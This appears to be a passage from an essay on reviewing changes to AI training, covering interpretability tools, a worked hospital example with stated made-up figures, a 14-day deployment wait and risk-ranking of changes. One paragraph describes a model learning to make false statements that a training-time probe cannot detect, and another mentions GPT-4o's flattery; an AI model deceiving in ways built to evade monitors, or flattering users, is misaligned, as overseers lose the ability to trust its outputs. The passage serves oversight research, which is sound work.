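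Goodfire gives the example of a model that learns from math solutions written in pirate slang. The model gets better at math but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire breaks the proposed change to the network into features and finds some for pirate speech, some for math and others for things like encouraging language. Simply blocking the pirate features fails because the model learns pirate speech another way. Goodfire says other methods can separate the math from the pirate speech, but admits that its methods so far handle only fairly simple behavior.

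This would replace some of the search with design, and could remove certain faults before testing. But Goodfire develops this technology commercially, so it has an interest in the conclusion, and much of its case rests on its own early experiments.

Using interpretability methods in training creates a problem for auditors. A probe is a small detector that reads a model's internal activity. If developers use one during training to discourage false statements, the model may learn to make false statements that the probe can't detect. Goodfire reports that it avoided this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, and that the probe could still detect false statements in the trained model. Goodfire suggests using some interpretability methods for training and keeping others for testing.

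That is the same sensible principle as a held-out test. But two methods may share a blind spot, just as separately written programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. An auditor should probably not tell the developer which methods are reserved.

### Reviewing one change

This example, with made-up figures, shows how a review could work. A group of hospitals uses an AI assistant to answer doctors' questions about medicines. The vendor's AI agent has tried 400 training settings, and the best one includes a penalty for long replies. It raised the share of correct answers on the vendor's 2,000 test questions from 71 to 73.5 percent. Nobody knows why shorter replies should be more accurate.

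The hospitals' reviewer starts with the record. An accuracy of 71 percent on 2,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.71 × 0.29 / 2,000), or about one percentage point. If all 400 settings were equally good and their errors were unrelated, the highest score would overstate that setting's accuracy by about three points. Because the settings were all tested on the same questions, their errors are related and the overstatement is smaller, but the reported gain could still be largely luck.

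The reviewer therefore gives both versions 10,000 new questions. The new version alone answers 560 correctly and the old version alone answers 440, a net gain of 120 questions, or 1.2 points. If the versions were equally good, this difference would have a standard error of √1,000, or about 32 questions. The gain is therefore almost certainly real, although it is about half what the vendor reported.

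Next, the vendor retrains the model without the length penalty, keeping the other settings the same. The gain falls to 0.2 points, so most of it seems to come from the penalty. The reviewer also notices that nearly every question in both tests was about one or two medicines. She writes 1,000 new questions about patients who take at least eight. The old version gets 68 percent of these right and the new one gets 61 percent.

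The reviewer then reads pairs of replies and sees that the new version stops before covering every possible interaction between the medicines. An interpretability audit would add little at this point, since anyone can see the fault in the text.

The reviewer can now approve the new version for questions about a single medicine and keep the old one for everything else. For the first month, only 5 percent of doctors get the new version, and pharmacists check a random sample of 3,000 answers. If they find no dangerous errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 1,000 for the rate of such errors. The vendor must also be able to restore the old version within an hour.

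Nobody in this story has found out why the penalty improved the other answers. The reviewer found the fault by noticing what the tests had in common, but could still have missed another fault, such as wrong doses for children, if no one had thought to test for it.

### Two weeks of waiting

A waiting period gives people time for such reviews. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. He called this an experiment.

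The timing makes sense because a faulty model could pass its faults on to its successors, and rolling back the original model would not remove them. Waiting also seems to cause little disruption, since researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

Two weeks is enough to find faults as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, which took about three days to become clear, though hundreds of millions of people were using GPT-4o. If 1,000 employees used a new model 20 times a day for 14 days, and someone checked all 280,000 uses and found no failures, this would only show that the failure rate was below about one in 93,000. The employees might also miss the most important faults, because the wait rules out the research in which those faults would matter. To look for them, testers would have to set similar research tasks in a separate environment and throw away the results.

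A wait accomplishes little unless people use it to investigate, and unless the company is willing to extend it when they find something.

### Which changes deserve the effort?

Developers can reasonably object that nobody could review every change this way. Karpathy's agent tried 700 changes in two days. A company that spent a month reviewing each of the 20 changes the agent kept would fall far behind its competitors, some of which might be less careful.

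The usual answer is to rank changes by risk, as the OCC suggests for banks. A faster routine that gives the same answers as the old one needs very little attention, even if nobody can explain the speedup. A new optimizer or learning rate needs held-out tests and tests under other conditions, since it can produce a different model. A new reward signal needs the full review, because it changes what the model learns to aim for.

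Ranking a change takes some understanding of it. OpenAI expected the effect of its April update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce the update beforehand. Developers who don't know why a change works can't easily predict how much else it will affect. It is safer to rank changes by what people can see without a theory, such as which part of training a change touches, how many users it will reach and whether anyone can undo it. By that standard, a new reward signal in a product with 500 million weekly users would have ranked near the top.

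Even low-ranked changes can add up, so an overseer should occasionally compare the current system with a much older one, as the FDA recommends.

Competition is a stronger argument against voluntary restraint than against rules that apply to everyone. When every company has to keep the same records and pass the same outside tests, none loses customers to a rival by complying. The 1852 steamboat law similarly applied to every owner. Such rules work less well across borders, because a foreign rival may not face them.

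Overseers can also reward developers for cooperating. A manufacturer with an FDA-approved plan doesn't have to file a new application for each planned update, which can save months. AI regulators could similarly let companies with reliable search records and outside testing release low-ranked changes immediately. The regulators would review only high-ranked changes in advance.
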